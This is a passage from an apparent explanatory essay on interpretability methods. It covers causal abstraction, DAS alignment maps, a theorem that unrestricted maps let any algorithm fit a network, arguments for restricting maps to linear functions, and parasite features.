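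### Whether testing can lead to better candidates

One reply is that all experimental science tests proposals. Chemists can't test a compound that nobody has thought of, but chemistry still makes progress. Scientists propose something, see where it fails and propose something better. In the cholesterol example, the diet experiments gave conflicting results, which was a reason to look for a finer division that the original hypothesis lacked.

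Interpretability research can work the same way. Researchers compared rival candidate models and found that the equality network stores relations between items. Research that looked inside a successful entailment variable found word identities. Failed swaps can suggest variables that the candidate model lacks, and *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for using them this way.

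Li and colleagues trained a small version of the language model GPT-2 to evaluate the logical formula "(X and Y) or Z", where X, Y and Z are simple comparisons between items in the input. The formula "(X or Z) and (Y or Z)" gives the same answers through different intermediate steps. They began with a deliberately incomplete candidate causal model whose only variable was the final answer. With DAS, they found a near-perfect match at the output position, as expected, and a partial match at an earlier position, with an IIA of about 0.78.

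To investigate the partial match, they linked every two inputs whose swaps worked in both directions, then looked for a large group of inputs that were almost all linked to one another. "X and Y" was nearly always False in this group, so the answer depended only on Z, and nearly always True in the remaining inputs. Swaps usually worked within each group and often failed between them, which suggested that the candidate needed a separate variable for "X and Y".

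A missing variable can produce a score like this. Suppose the swapped subspace holds only Z, and X, Y and Z are each True half of the time. When Z is True in the source, both the network and the candidate give True after the swap. When Z is False in the source, the network gives the value of "X and Y" in the base, while the candidate predicts its value in the source. These agree 62.5% of the time. Overall, about 81% of swaps pass, close to the measured 78%, even though the subspace doesn't hold the final answer.

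Li and colleagues added "X and Y" to the candidate, and DAS found a near-perfect match for that variable. They repeated the procedure at another partial match and found that X was the next missing variable. They eventually recovered the whole hierarchy, starting from a candidate that contained only the answer. The experiment shows that researchers can use failed swaps to find a better algorithm.

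But this method works only when some swaps fail. Li and colleagues got their first clue from the imperfect match at the earlier position. The near-perfect match at the output would have left them almost nothing to investigate. The entailment variable in BERT had an IIA of 1.00, so there were no failed swaps to group and no pattern to suggest that the variable was based on two words. A missing step is hardest to notice when the candidate already predicts every tested output. False variables can also pass the test, as parasite features do, and their high scores would hide the failures a researcher needs to see.

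A researcher also has to recognise what separates the groups. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to predict an input's group from the truth values of X, Y and Z, and found that "X and Y" separated the groups. They could do this because they had designed the task and knew its parts. A second classifier, which used features extracted from the model's activations, also predicted the groups well. This is encouraging because extracting such features doesn't require knowing the parts in advance. But a researcher would still have to turn a useful feature into a named variable with a known role in an algorithm.

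### Tasks that people don't understand

The examples so far all involve tasks that a person can do. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, point out that researchers can propose steps for adding two-digit numbers because people have mastered addition. They argue that listing candidates is impossible for a system that people do not fully understand, such as a network trained on protein folding. Such a network would have to use the order of a protein's amino acids to predict the three-dimensional shape the protein folds into.

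DAS needs the candidate causal model to supply its training labels, so a shortage of ideas is not the only difficulty. When the task is adding numbers, anyone can work out what the answer should be after a change to the carry. To label a swap between two proteins, a researcher would need a causal model that gives the shape resulting from an unusual combination of intermediate values. If nobody can write that model, DAS has no labels to train on.

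A partial candidate might still work. Biologists know that some stretches of a protein form a helix, so a researcher could look for a variable that represents whether a particular stretch forms one. The expected output would then cover only that stretch. Success would be evidence that the network represents a concept known to biology. But the candidate would leave the rest of the computation in a final step that nobody has described, as the second equality candidate did with the last two items.

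Failed swaps could help here too, by separating the proteins for which the helix variable works from those for which it doesn't. A biologist might see what the second group has in common and discover a variable that nobody had proposed. But if the relevant property has no counterpart in existing biology, the researcher may be unable to tell what distinguishes the two groups. The reply from ordinary science is therefore strongest where people would recognise the missing variable after seeing which swaps failed. It is much weaker for a network whose intermediate steps correspond to nothing people already know, which is why Saulus and colleagues try to learn the high-level model from measurements of the network itself.

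## Why any algorithm fits when the map is unrestricted

A researcher can reject a candidate algorithm only if some swaps fail, and whether they fail depends partly on which alignment maps the researcher allows. Geiger and colleagues define the distributed interchange intervention for any invertible function, but DAS searches only rotations. Sutter and colleagues dropped that restriction and proved that, under five assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task, some invertible map makes the algorithm fit the network perfectly.

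### A wrong algorithm that fits "p and q"

The two-neuron network that computes "p and q" is small enough to show how a wrong algorithm can fit. This example does not come from either paper. One candidate algorithm has two intermediate variables, "are p and q equal?" and "is p true?", and outputs True when both answers are yes. It gives the right output on all four inputs, because p and q are both true exactly when they are equal and p is true.

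This describes the network poorly, because the network checks a weighted sum of the inputs against a threshold of 1.8 and never compares p with q.

Rotating the activations by −20 degrees gives two coordinates that equal p and q. Now add a second step to the map, which moves the four points that the network can produce:

| Input, after the rotation | Are p and q equal? | Is p true? | New description |
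|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Yes | No | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | No | No | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | No | Yes | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | Yes | Yes | (1, 1) |

The second step leaves every other point of the plane where it is. No two points end up in the same place, so the whole map is invertible.

If the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 0), their descriptions are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Replacing the base's answer to "are p and q equal?" with the source's gives (1, 1). Reversing the map turns this into p = 1 and q = 1, for which the network outputs True, as the algorithm predicts. But q was 0 in both inputs, so the value q = 1 came from the map.

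All the other swaps work too. After any swap, the values of the two variables together describe one of the four inputs, and only (1, 1) leads to True. The IIA is 100% over all 16 combinations of base and source for each variable alone, and over all 64 combinations when both variables come from separate sources. The intermediate variables also have the right values after every swap, so checking them as well as the output would still reveal no error.

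No linear map can do this. With (1, 0) as the base, p is true, so the output after swapping "are p and q equal?" should match the source's value. The sources (0, 0) and (1, 1) should give True, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) should give False. Under a linear map, a swap changes the activations by a fixed matrix M times the difference between the source's activations and the base's. The output before the network checks its sign is

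O(s) = w · (h(b) + M(h(s) − h(b))) − 1.8,

where h(b) and h(s) are the hidden activations on the base and source, and multiplying by w adds the two neurons. Each hidden activation is a weighted sum of p and q. For a fixed base, O(s) is therefore also a weighted sum of the source's p and q, plus a constant, which means that

O(0, 0) + O(1, 1) = O(0, 1) + O(1, 0).

The left side has to be positive because both of its outputs should give True, but the right side can't be positive because both of its outputs should give False. The same conflict arises with (1, 1) as the base. A linear map gets at least one source wrong for each of these two bases, so it passes at most 14 of the 16 swaps of this variable, an IIA of 87.5%.

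The successful map moves four isolated points and nothing around them, but a smooth map would work as well. If we plot p horizontally and q vertically, the map only has to swap (0, 0) with (0, 1) and leave the other two inputs alone. The vertical coordinate is then 1 when p and q are equal and 0 otherwise. A smooth map can do this by rotating everything within a distance of ½ from the point (0, ½) by half a turn, with the rotation fading smoothly to nothing by a distance of 1. This map is invertible because each point keeps its distance from the centre, and it leaves (1, 0) and (1, 1) in place because both are more than 1 away.

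### What the theorem covers

Sutter and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that an algorithm is an "input-restricted distributed abstraction" of a network whenever the two meet the five assumptions. "Distributed" means the match may go through an alignment map at each layer. "Input-restricted" means the researcher sets variables only to values they take on some input, including in runs that earlier swaps have changed. Interchange interventions insert only such values, so the theorem applies to the condition that researchers test in practice. It does not settle whether the algorithm and the network also agree after interventions that set values no input could supply, which a stricter condition requires.

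"Any algorithm" means any algorithm that computes the same function as the network, so one that gives wrong answers on ordinary inputs doesn't fit. The pairwise, direct and counting algorithms for hierarchical equality would all fit the same network, and so would any other decomposition that satisfies the assumptions, including those nobody has written down.

In plain words, the assumptions are:

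1. The inputs are countable, which means that one could put them in a list, even an endless one. Text qualifies because there are finitely many strings of each length. Digital images of a fixed size also qualify, because each pixel has a limited number of possible colours.
2. No layer loses information about the input. Two different inputs never produce the same activations, a property that mathematicians call injectivity.
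3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some set of activations at that layer would make the rest of the network rank that answer strictly first. The network never has to produce those activations on a real input.
4. The algorithm's steps fit the layers. Each variable can have a coordinate of its own, with later steps in later layers, and every layer has at least one coordinate left over.
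5. The network solves the task on every input.

These assumptions require the network to have room for the variables in the right order, but they don't otherwise concern how it gets from the input to the answer.

### How the proof builds the map

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time, starting from the input. If a layer holds none of the algorithm's variables, the map leaves that layer's activations unchanged. Otherwise, the construction has five steps.

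1. *Label the states.* Call a layer's activations a visited state if some input produces them, with or without swaps in earlier layers. The map gives each visited state a different number in every coordinate, so any single coordinate identifies the whole state. There are enough labels because the visited states are countable, while the real numbers are too numerous to list.
2. *Read the variables from the labels.* No layer has lost information, so the label on a state is enough to recover the value of every variable that the algorithm has computed so far. For each variable, the translation from network to algorithm is a look-up table from labels to values.
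3. *Work out the required output.* A swap combines coordinates from different states. The swapped coordinates identify the sources, and the leftover coordinate still identifies the base. Together they determine the value of every variable after the swap, and so the output that the algorithm predicts.
4. *Choose activations that give this output.* The map must turn the mixed description back into activations. The proof picks activations that the network never visits and from which the remaining layers give the required output.
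5. *Fill in the rest of the space.* Only countably many points have a partner so far, so one can pair off all the remaining points and make the map invertible everywhere.

The fourth step needs many suitable activations, because two mixed descriptions can't share the same ones in an invertible map. The third assumption guarantees at least one set of activations for each output. Since the required answer ranks strictly first there and the network is continuous, it also ranks first for all activations close enough to that point. This region contains uncountably many points, while there are only countably many visited states and mixed descriptions, so the proof can assign each mixed description its own unused point. At the next layer, the proof treats the states that these chosen activations produce as visited states.

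The leftover coordinate matters when the last step of an algorithm uses more than the swapped variable. For example, one candidate algorithm for hierarchical equality stores only whether the first pair matches, then compares the last two items at the end. If a swap replaced the whole layer, it would erase the base's last two items along with its first pair. Because the leftover coordinate still identifies the base, those two items can still be looked up.

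The construction also works on the "p and q" network, again with new arithmetic. If we number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4 and write each input's number in both coordinates, the description of (1, 0) is (3, 3). This network has no leftover coordinate and doesn't need one here, because the last step uses only the two variables. The coordinates can form 16 descriptions. Four belong to real inputs, and the other 12 appear only after swaps.

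The table shows four of those 12 and compares the ordinary algorithm, which stores p and q, with the odd one.

| Mixed description | First coordinate comes from | Second coordinate comes from | Output for "p" and "q" | Output for "equal" and "p" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | True | False |
| (1, 3) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | False | True |
| (4, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | False | True |
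| (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | False | False |

To fit the odd algorithm, the map can send (1, 3) to neuron activations of 1 and 1, where the network's output is 0.2, and (3, 2) to −1 and −1, where the output is −3.8. To fit the ordinary algorithm, the map swaps these two destinations. It treats the other mixed descriptions similarly, and the labels and the network's weights don't change. In both cases, the list of destinations copies the algorithm's predictions.

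The simpler map in the first example didn't need invented activations, because every combination of "equal" and "is p true?" happened to describe a real input. This isn't true in general, so the general proof maps mixed states that no real input produces to activations that give the right output. The map supplies all the structure of the algorithm, while the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and have some activation that produces each answer.

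Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is vacuous without some limit on the map. Their conclusion resembles older arguments in philosophy that almost any physical system runs any program. An unrestricted map also leaves researchers no way to improve a candidate algorithm. Every algorithm for the task scores 100%, so scores cannot rank the candidates, and adding more candidates does not help. Li and colleagues found missing variables by grouping the swaps that failed, but with an unrestricted map no swaps fail.

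### Where the assumptions can fail

Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions about lost information and reachable outputs stronger than the others. A network can lose information, for example, when a common type of neuron sets every negative value to zero, or when a layer is too narrow to hold everything in the previous one.

The hand-built network for hierarchical equality shows that lost information can rule out an algorithm under every map. Its first hidden layer holds only the differences between paired items. If the items are numbers, the inputs 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, 3, 2, 2 both set all four neurons to zero. Suppose the candidate algorithm stores the identity of the first item, and the base input is 1, 1, 2, 2. Taking the first item from the source 1, 1, 2, 2 changes nothing, so the output should be True. Taking it from the source 3, 3, 2, 2 gives 3, 1, 2, 2, so the output should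 be False. But both sources produce the same activations in this layer, so the network gives the same output after either swap, and that output must be wrong for one of them.

Trained networks may not discard information so completely. Sutter and colleagues generated 1,280,000 random inputs for their trained equality network and found no two with the same hidden state in any of ten repetitions. But in the third layer, the closest two states they found with the same output were only about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.09 for the closest two with different outputs. A map would need extremely fine resolution to use the information that distinguishes such close states.

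Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely loses no information at any layer when its weights are randomly initialized. For two different inputs to produce the same activations at some layer, a randomly drawn weight would have to take one exact value, which has probability zero. There are only countably many pairs of inputs, so the probability that this happens for any pair is also zero.

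That proof covers only untrained networks and the activations of all tokens together. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), which studies injectivity for the hidden states that prompts produce, emphasizes both limits when it discusses earlier work. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) treat injectivity as a general property of transformers and rely on it to assume that a hidden state contains enough information about the variable they swap.

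Researchers usually search at one token, which makes both assumptions harder to meet. In a model that reads from left to right, the activations at an early token can't depend on later tokens, so two prompts that differ only at the end have the same activations at that early token. Reaching every output is also harder because the model predicts the next word from the last token, so changing an early token's activations in the final layer has no effect on the prediction. No one-token map, however flexible, can make an algorithm fit at such a location.

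Even with the whole layer available, a language model may be unable to produce some outputs. The model gives each token a score by multiplying its final activations by a list of numbers for that token. If one token's list is an average of the lists for several others, its score is the average of theirs, so it can never be strictly highest. Such limits arise because the final layer has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, which researchers call the softmax bottleneck. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that tokens which can never rank first are rare in practice. The proof also only needs the required token to rank first, so the token's exact probability doesn't matter.

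The fourth assumption excludes algorithms with too many steps in sequence. Alpaca has 32 layers, so a procedure that passes a carry through 100 columns, one column per layer, would not fit into a single run. The researcher could merge some of the steps, but the result would be a different candidate algorithm. Sutter and colleagues expect most reasonable algorithms to fit because current networks are so large.

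The assumption that inputs are countable holds for text but formally fails for Sutter and colleagues' equality network, which takes a list of four real numbers as its input. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the number of possible inputs is finite in practice, but this also limits how many labels the map can use. A 32-bit coordinate has about 4.3 billion possible values, while a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion possible three-token prompts. A single coordinate therefore can't give each prompt the distinct label that the proof requires. This matters less when a variable has many coordinates, as it usually does in practice, or when the researcher tests a limited set of inputs.

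The proof assumes that the model solves the task on every input, because a run without any swaps must also agree with the algorithm. Few language models do, but researchers can meet this assumption by excluding the inputs that the model gets wrong, as the MIB benchmark does.

### Whether anyone could find such a map

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent can learn it from limited data or that a map fitted to some inputs will work on others. Sutter and colleagues call the construction a form of "extreme overfitting" because it depends on perfect information about the hidden states and how the rest of the network responds to them.

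The number of cases grows quickly. Suppose an algorithm has two variables in a layer and the map uses one leftover coordinate. Replacing both variables with values from separate source inputs combines three states, so a task with 10,000 inputs has 10,000³, or a trillion, combinations. The map must send each combination to a state that produces the right output. By comparison, a rotation of a layer with 16 neurons has only 120 adjustable angles.

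By definition, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if a suitable map exists, however hard it is to find. If nearly every algorithm meets that condition, we learn almost nothing about the network when one does. In practice, researchers train a map from a particular family of functions on a finite set of examples. This search can still fail for some algorithms, and the theorem does not show which ones.

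Sutter and colleagues argue that tests on new inputs should therefore be central. There is no reason to expect a map that has memorised its training examples to work on unfamiliar ones, and in one of their experiments a trained map failed on names that were not in its training data.

But generalisation can't exclude every wrong algorithm. The map for "are p and q equal?" and "is p true?" passes on every input that the network accepts, so no new input can make it fail. The map also doesn't need a huge look-up table, since a single smooth twist is enough. Sutter and colleagues also report that many of their trained maps worked on unseen test data, a result they say the theorem doesn't explain.

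## Reasons for restricting the map to linear functions

Once researchers limit the alignment map, swaps can fail again, and a low score can be evidence against an algorithm. But Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish which limit to choose. DAS allows only rotations. One could defend that choice by arguing that rotations are easy to compute, that networks encode variables linearly, or that a more flexible map would carry out part of the algorithm itself.

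### Ease of computation

When Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS, they wrote that it would also be well defined for nonlinear maps that are invertible and differentiable, "but efficient implementation becomes harder". DAS has to undo the map after every swap. Undoing a rotation takes one multiplication by the transpose of its matrix, which is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged. Many nonlinear functions have no inverse, or only one that is slow to compute.

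Sutter and colleagues avoided the difficulty of inverting nonlinear maps by using reversible networks, which are designed to be easy to invert. Rotations are also easy to invert, which helps explain why the first version of DAS used them, but this is no reason to trust a linear result more than a nonlinear one. Geiger and colleagues were also motivated by Paul Smolensky's proposal from the 1980s that networks represent concepts as patterns across many neurons, and that a change of coordinates can reveal them.

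### How networks encode variables

Restricting the map to rotations loses nothing if networks store the relevant variables in linear subspaces. Several versions of this claim share the name "linear representation hypothesis", which *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls a family of hypotheses. The strongest version is that networks encode every feature as a single direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges a strong claim of this kind almost certainly false for language models, but finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some features well. DAS needs each variable of the candidate algorithm to have its own subspace, which the researcher can swap without disturbing the others, but that subspace can have any number of dimensions.

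Two features of neural networks are reasons to expect them to represent variables in linear subspaces. Their layers mostly compute weighted sums of activations, so a later neuron can extract a variable in one step if the variable lies along a direction. Many networks also rescale their activations between layers, which may favour representing variables as directions because rescaling changes the length of an activation vector more than its direction.

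Experiments have found linear encodings of many variables. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes linear representations of place and time, and a direction that separates true statements from false ones across topics. It also covers a theorem that, under certain conditions, if one model has a given linear property, so does every model with the same output probabilities. Under those conditions, the property can't be an accident of one training run.

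*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out two gaps in this evidence. First, much of it comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a variable from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the variable, but not that the network uses it. Second, the main theoretical arguments for linearity apply only to the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

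The same model can encode some facts linearly and others nonlinearly. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Merullo and colleagues (2025) of two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B. A linear function could turn a model's activations for a country into those for its capital, but this failed for companies and their chief executives. The linear relation tended to appear when the two names often occurred together in the training data. Earlier researchers had found the same contrast in a model that had learned both relations well, so a linear method can miss relations that a model has learned.

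Whether a linear map works also depends on which variable researchers choose. Researchers trained a small language model on records of the board game Othello, and early work suggested that it represented the board nonlinearly. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues (2023) then trained linear probes to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's, and accuracy rose to 99%.

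Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions, but the translation is nonlinear. A piece is black if "it belongs to the current player" and "Black is to move" are both true or both false. This has the same form as "are p and q equal?", whose answer no linear map could isolate in the two-neuron network. A researcher who considered only whether pieces were black or white would get a poor score with a linear map, and might blame the map for a problem caused by the choice of variable.

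### Onions, circles and spirals

The clearest example of a nonlinear code comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update the same activations at each step. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat sequences. Geiger, Harding and Icard explain that the direction of an activation pattern stores which symbol appeared, and its order of magnitude stores where in the sequence it appeared.

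A small example shows why a linear map can't separate the positions. Suppose symbol A points along the first axis, symbol B points along the second, and the network adds the first symbol at full size and the second at one tenth. The four possible sequences give these activations:

- A, A gives (1.1, 0).
- A, B gives (1, 0.1).
- B, A gives (0.1, 1).
- B, B gives (0, 1.1).

To identify the second symbol, a linear readout would have to score both sequences that end in A above both that end in B. Scoring (A, A) above (A, B) requires more weight on the first axis than on the second, while scoring (B, A) above (A, B) requires more weight on the second. No linear readout can meet both requirements, but a nonlinear function can easily identify the second symbol.

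Other codes that researchers cite against linearity are less of a problem for DAS. Lee and colleagues list Engels and colleagues (2025), who found that language models arrange days of the week and months of the year in circles, and Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), in which numbers lie on a spiral. Circles and spirals need more than one direction, but they fit in a subspace with a few dimensions.

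| Code | Networks | Does one direction hold the variable? | Can a linear subspace hold it separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onion (symbols by position) | Small recurrent networks | No | No |
| Circle (days, months) | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B | No | Yes, a plane |
| Spiral (numbers in two-digit addition) | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B | No | Yes, the space that the spiral spans |

Addition on a circle also shows that a network can encode numbers linearly but compute with them nonlinearly. If angles a and b represent two numbers, the position of their sum depends on products of coordinates, since cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. The network has to compute the sum nonlinearly, but a linear map can still pick out the plane for each number before the addition and the plane for the result afterwards. Restricting the alignment map to linear functions therefore doesn't restrict the steps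 of the algorithm.

Curved codes matter more when a researcher wants to move a network gradually from one value to another. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and fitted a curve through the average activations for each answer. When they moved the activations along this curve, the model's most probable answer went through the days in order, but when they moved them in a straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) likewise reports that straight-line changes push a model's predictions away from the intended distribution, while changes along the curve keep them closer to it.

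Wurgaft and colleagues' experiment is evidence against straight paths, but not against linear subspaces. The straight and curved paths start and end at the same points, and the curve lies in a 64-dimensional linear subspace. A swap in DAS doesn't pass through intermediate values. If the researcher swaps the whole plane that contains the circle, a source that means Friday moves the base's representation to exactly where the network represents Friday.

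The points between the days may not represent anything in the network. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around the weekday circle in an early layer of the same model. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if the circle held seven separate states. They then checked whether positions between days represented the time of day. They found that 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane. Moving activations along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, but moving them outside the plane, in the direction that separated early hours from late ones, shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

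Day and hour therefore have nearly separate subspaces, as a linear alignment map requires. But this is only one pair of variables, and Gupta and colleagues caution that a network can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle in its computation.

Geiger, Harding and Icard stated in their 2025 paper that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. Onion codes don't contradict this because they come from small networks trained on a single task. Circles and spirals don't either, because they fit in linear subspaces. The closest challenge is Kim's *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026), which reports a feature that affects the behaviour of two language models and that a linear map, trained in the same way as the nonlinear one, largely misses. But a flexible map can create an effect as well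 as find one, so better results with a nonlinear map don't establish how the network encodes the feature.

Geiger, Harding and Icard note that much of the research they cite assumes linear maps can find the causal structure if it is there. The lack of a settled counterexample is weak evidence that none exists, because researchers who use only linear maps will mostly discover linear variables.

### When the map does the computing

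Even if language models encode some variables nonlinearly, researchers have a reason to keep the map simple, because a map that is too flexible can make almost any network count as running the algorithm. Philosophers met the same problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to run a program. An early answer was that the system's states must map to the program's states so that the two change in step. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that this condition is far too easy to meet.

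Suppose a rock warms up in the sun and passes through four physical states, r1 to r4, and a program goes through the states A, B, A, B. If we define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock goes through the same sequence as the program. This match comes entirely from how we defined A and B, and we could write similar definitions for any other four-step sequence.

David Chalmers replied with a stricter condition. He described a program's state as a list of components, each of which must correspond to its own part of the physical system. The parts must affect one another as the program's components do, including in situations that never arise. The labels on the rock fail this condition because we can't use them to predict what the rock would do if it started in a different state, and they don't pick out parts that we could change separately.

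Causal abstraction similarly requires a system to break into causally connected parts, and interchange interventions test whether it does. But with an unrestricted alignment map, one can define the parts in any way, so this requirement doesn't exclude odd descriptions. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore treat Sutter and colleagues' theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's.

Their own example builds the direct algorithm for hierarchical equality as a small circuit, then re-describes it with the pairwise algorithm's variables. If D1 is the circuit's variable for the first pair and D2 is its complete answer, then B1 equals D1, and B2 is True when D1 and D2 agree. As before, setting B1 means rewiring D2 as well as overwriting D1, because no part of the circuit compares only the last two items.

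Restricting the map to linear functions would exclude this re-description. If 1 stands for True and 0 for False, then B2 = 1 − D1 − D2 + 2·D1·D2, which is nonlinear because it contains the product D1·D2. If the layer holds only D1 and D2, the argument about "are p and q equal?" also rules out every other linear map. The restriction matches the intuition that the direct circuit doesn't really run the pairwise algorithm.

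Geiger, Harding and Icard, however, don't require linear maps in their definition of implementation. They are inclined to accept even the strange re-description as an implementation, because it correctly predicts the result of every intervention in the pairwise algorithm. In their view, the intuition that something is wrong comes from the separate question of whether the description is a good explanation. We usually want to know how a system will behave on new inputs or after further training, and most tasks have no complete list of cases.

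They imagine a child who can compare two shapes with each other and two faces with each other, then say whether the two relations match. If the child uses the pairwise algorithm and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces, because comparing the arrows gives a value for B2 and the last step stays the same. We couldn't expect this of the direct circuit, because its second variable depends on all four items. The pairwise description fits both systems on the old inputs, but it supports the prediction about arrows only for a system that has a separate part for the second comparison.

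On this account, a good map uses parts native to how the network works. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that this may partly justify linear maps, since later parts of a network can easily read a linearly encoded variable. They also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps to locate variables and could then predict how models would perform on changed versions of a task. A changed version of the price comparison, for example, could give the prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

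This supports judging a map by its predictions more than it supports requiring the map to be linear. To show that linear maps predict better, researchers would have to compare them with nonlinear maps on the same changes to a task. Geiger, Harding and Icard leave the choice of restriction open and expect that the right one may differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task.

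A linear map can still supply some of the structure itself. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on randomly initialised networks that performed at chance on hierarchical equality. DAS couldn't raise IIA in small networks, but it could in networks with far more neurons than the 16 input dimensions. A wide random layer contains many accidental functions of the input, and a rotation can select combinations that happen to be useful. Linear maps can also give high scores to parasite features, which pass the test through connections that the network itself doesn't make.

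### What carries over from probing

Researchers who use probes had already argued about how flexible a probe should be. A probe that is too simple can miss information in the network, while one that is too powerful can learn the task itself or memorise the answers, so that its accuracy is weak evidence about the network. Lee and colleagues mention a study by Hewitt and Manning (2019), who kept their probe linear so that it could recover the grammatical structure of sentences from a network's activations without learning to parse.

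One remedy is the control task proposed by Hewitt and Liang (2019), which trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If the probe also does well on those, it can memorise, so its accuracy on the real labels means less. Sutter and colleagues note that Arora and colleagues have already used this idea in causal abstraction research.

Control tasks can expose a map that works like a huge look-up table, but they can miss simpler misleading maps. In the "p and q" network, a rotation and one smooth twist made the wrong algorithm fit perfectly. A family of maps limited to those two operations would usually do badly on arbitrary labels, so it would pass the control and still support the wrong algorithm.

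Another remedy is to report accuracy at several levels of complexity. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) did this for probes, and researchers can do the same for alignment maps by plotting IIA against map size. The plot shows how flexible the map must be for an algorithm to fit, but not how much flexibility is too much.

Voita and Titov (2020) combined a probe's accuracy and complexity into one measure, called description length. It is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A more complex probe therefore achieves a shorter description length only if its better predictions save more bits than its added complexity uses.

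Description length is the most promising of these ideas for causal abstraction because it can be used to choose between maps. But the number of bits needed to describe a map depends on the code. A code that describes rotations in few bits will favour linear encodings, so choosing that code reintroduces the preference for linearity. A fair comparison would also have to count the bits needed to describe the algorithm. Otherwise a researcher could move steps out of the map and into a more complicated candidate algorithm without adding to the total.

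The problem is harder for alignment maps than for probes because a probe only reads activations, while an alignment map also converts mixed descriptions back into activations and puts them into the network. The theorem's proof depends on choosing those activations freely, and a remedy designed to limit what a probe can read doesn't prevent this. Researchers would also need to check whether the activations after a swap resemble ones the network produces on its own.

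### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who use only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly, but if they allow any map, every algorithm fits. For maps of intermediate complexity, researchers have no principled way to decide how much added complexity a gain in IIA justifies.

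Suppose a researcher studying the "p and q" network has thought only of the algorithm that computes whether p and q are equal and whether p is true. A linear map scores at most 87.5% on swaps of the first variable. Adding the smooth twist raises the score to 100% and takes about five more numbers, for its centre, two radii and angle. We know this gain doesn't justify the extra numbers, because the network never compares p with q. In a large network, though, a researcher might see the same improvement after correctly adding a twist to capture a nonlinear variable.

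Comparing the proposed algorithm with the one that stores p and q would be enough to choose between them in this case, because the latter scores 100% with a rotation alone. But researchers can use the simplicity of the map to rank only algorithms that someone has proposed.

Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case whether to use linear maps. Linear maps may be a good choice if researchers have reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, researchers may have to investigate a trade-off between the map's accuracy and its complexity.

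This advice is sensible but hard to follow. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linear encoding makes sense only for a particular model, location, feature and set of inputs, so evidence about one variable may not apply to another. The best evidence that a particular variable is linearly encoded is often a successful linear intervention, but the researcher is still deciding whether to use one.

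Sutter and colleagues themselves lean towards linear maps. In one experiment, they followed a language model through training and found that the best scores with linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, while a complex nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout. It seems reasonable to prefer a score that depends on what the model can do. But they write that they cannot formalize this intuition, and they point out that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so these maps may also have learned part of the task. A score that rises as the model improves could still belong to the wrong algorithm, since a better model may contain more information that the map can use.

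Linearity is sometimes just a convenience assumption. Lee and colleagues found that a substantial share of papers cite the linear representation hypothesis mainly to justify linear tools, often without testing it for the layer and feature in question. In general, though, the restriction has more justification than convenience. Many variables have linear encodings, and a linear map can't perform simple operations such as checking whether two values agree, so it leaves more of the computation to the network. A high score with a linear map is therefore better evidence for an algorithm than the same score with a flexible one. However, a low score is evidence only against algorithms whose variables the network would store linearly, and researchers seldom know in advance which algorithms those are.

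## False hypotheses that pass with linear maps

A linear map can't check whether two values agree, but it can connect a direction that carries information with another direction that changes the output. If the network doesn't connect these directions itself, a swap can make it behave as if it ran an algorithm it never runs. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues explain how this happens and report examples in language models, using maps only slightly more flexible than the rotations in DAS.

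### An unused neuron that seems to choose the verb

The thought experiment starts with a language model that follows English grammar, continuing "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". Some direction in one of its layers controls this choice. A second model is identical except for an extra neuron in that layer, whose activation is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so both models give the same output on every input.

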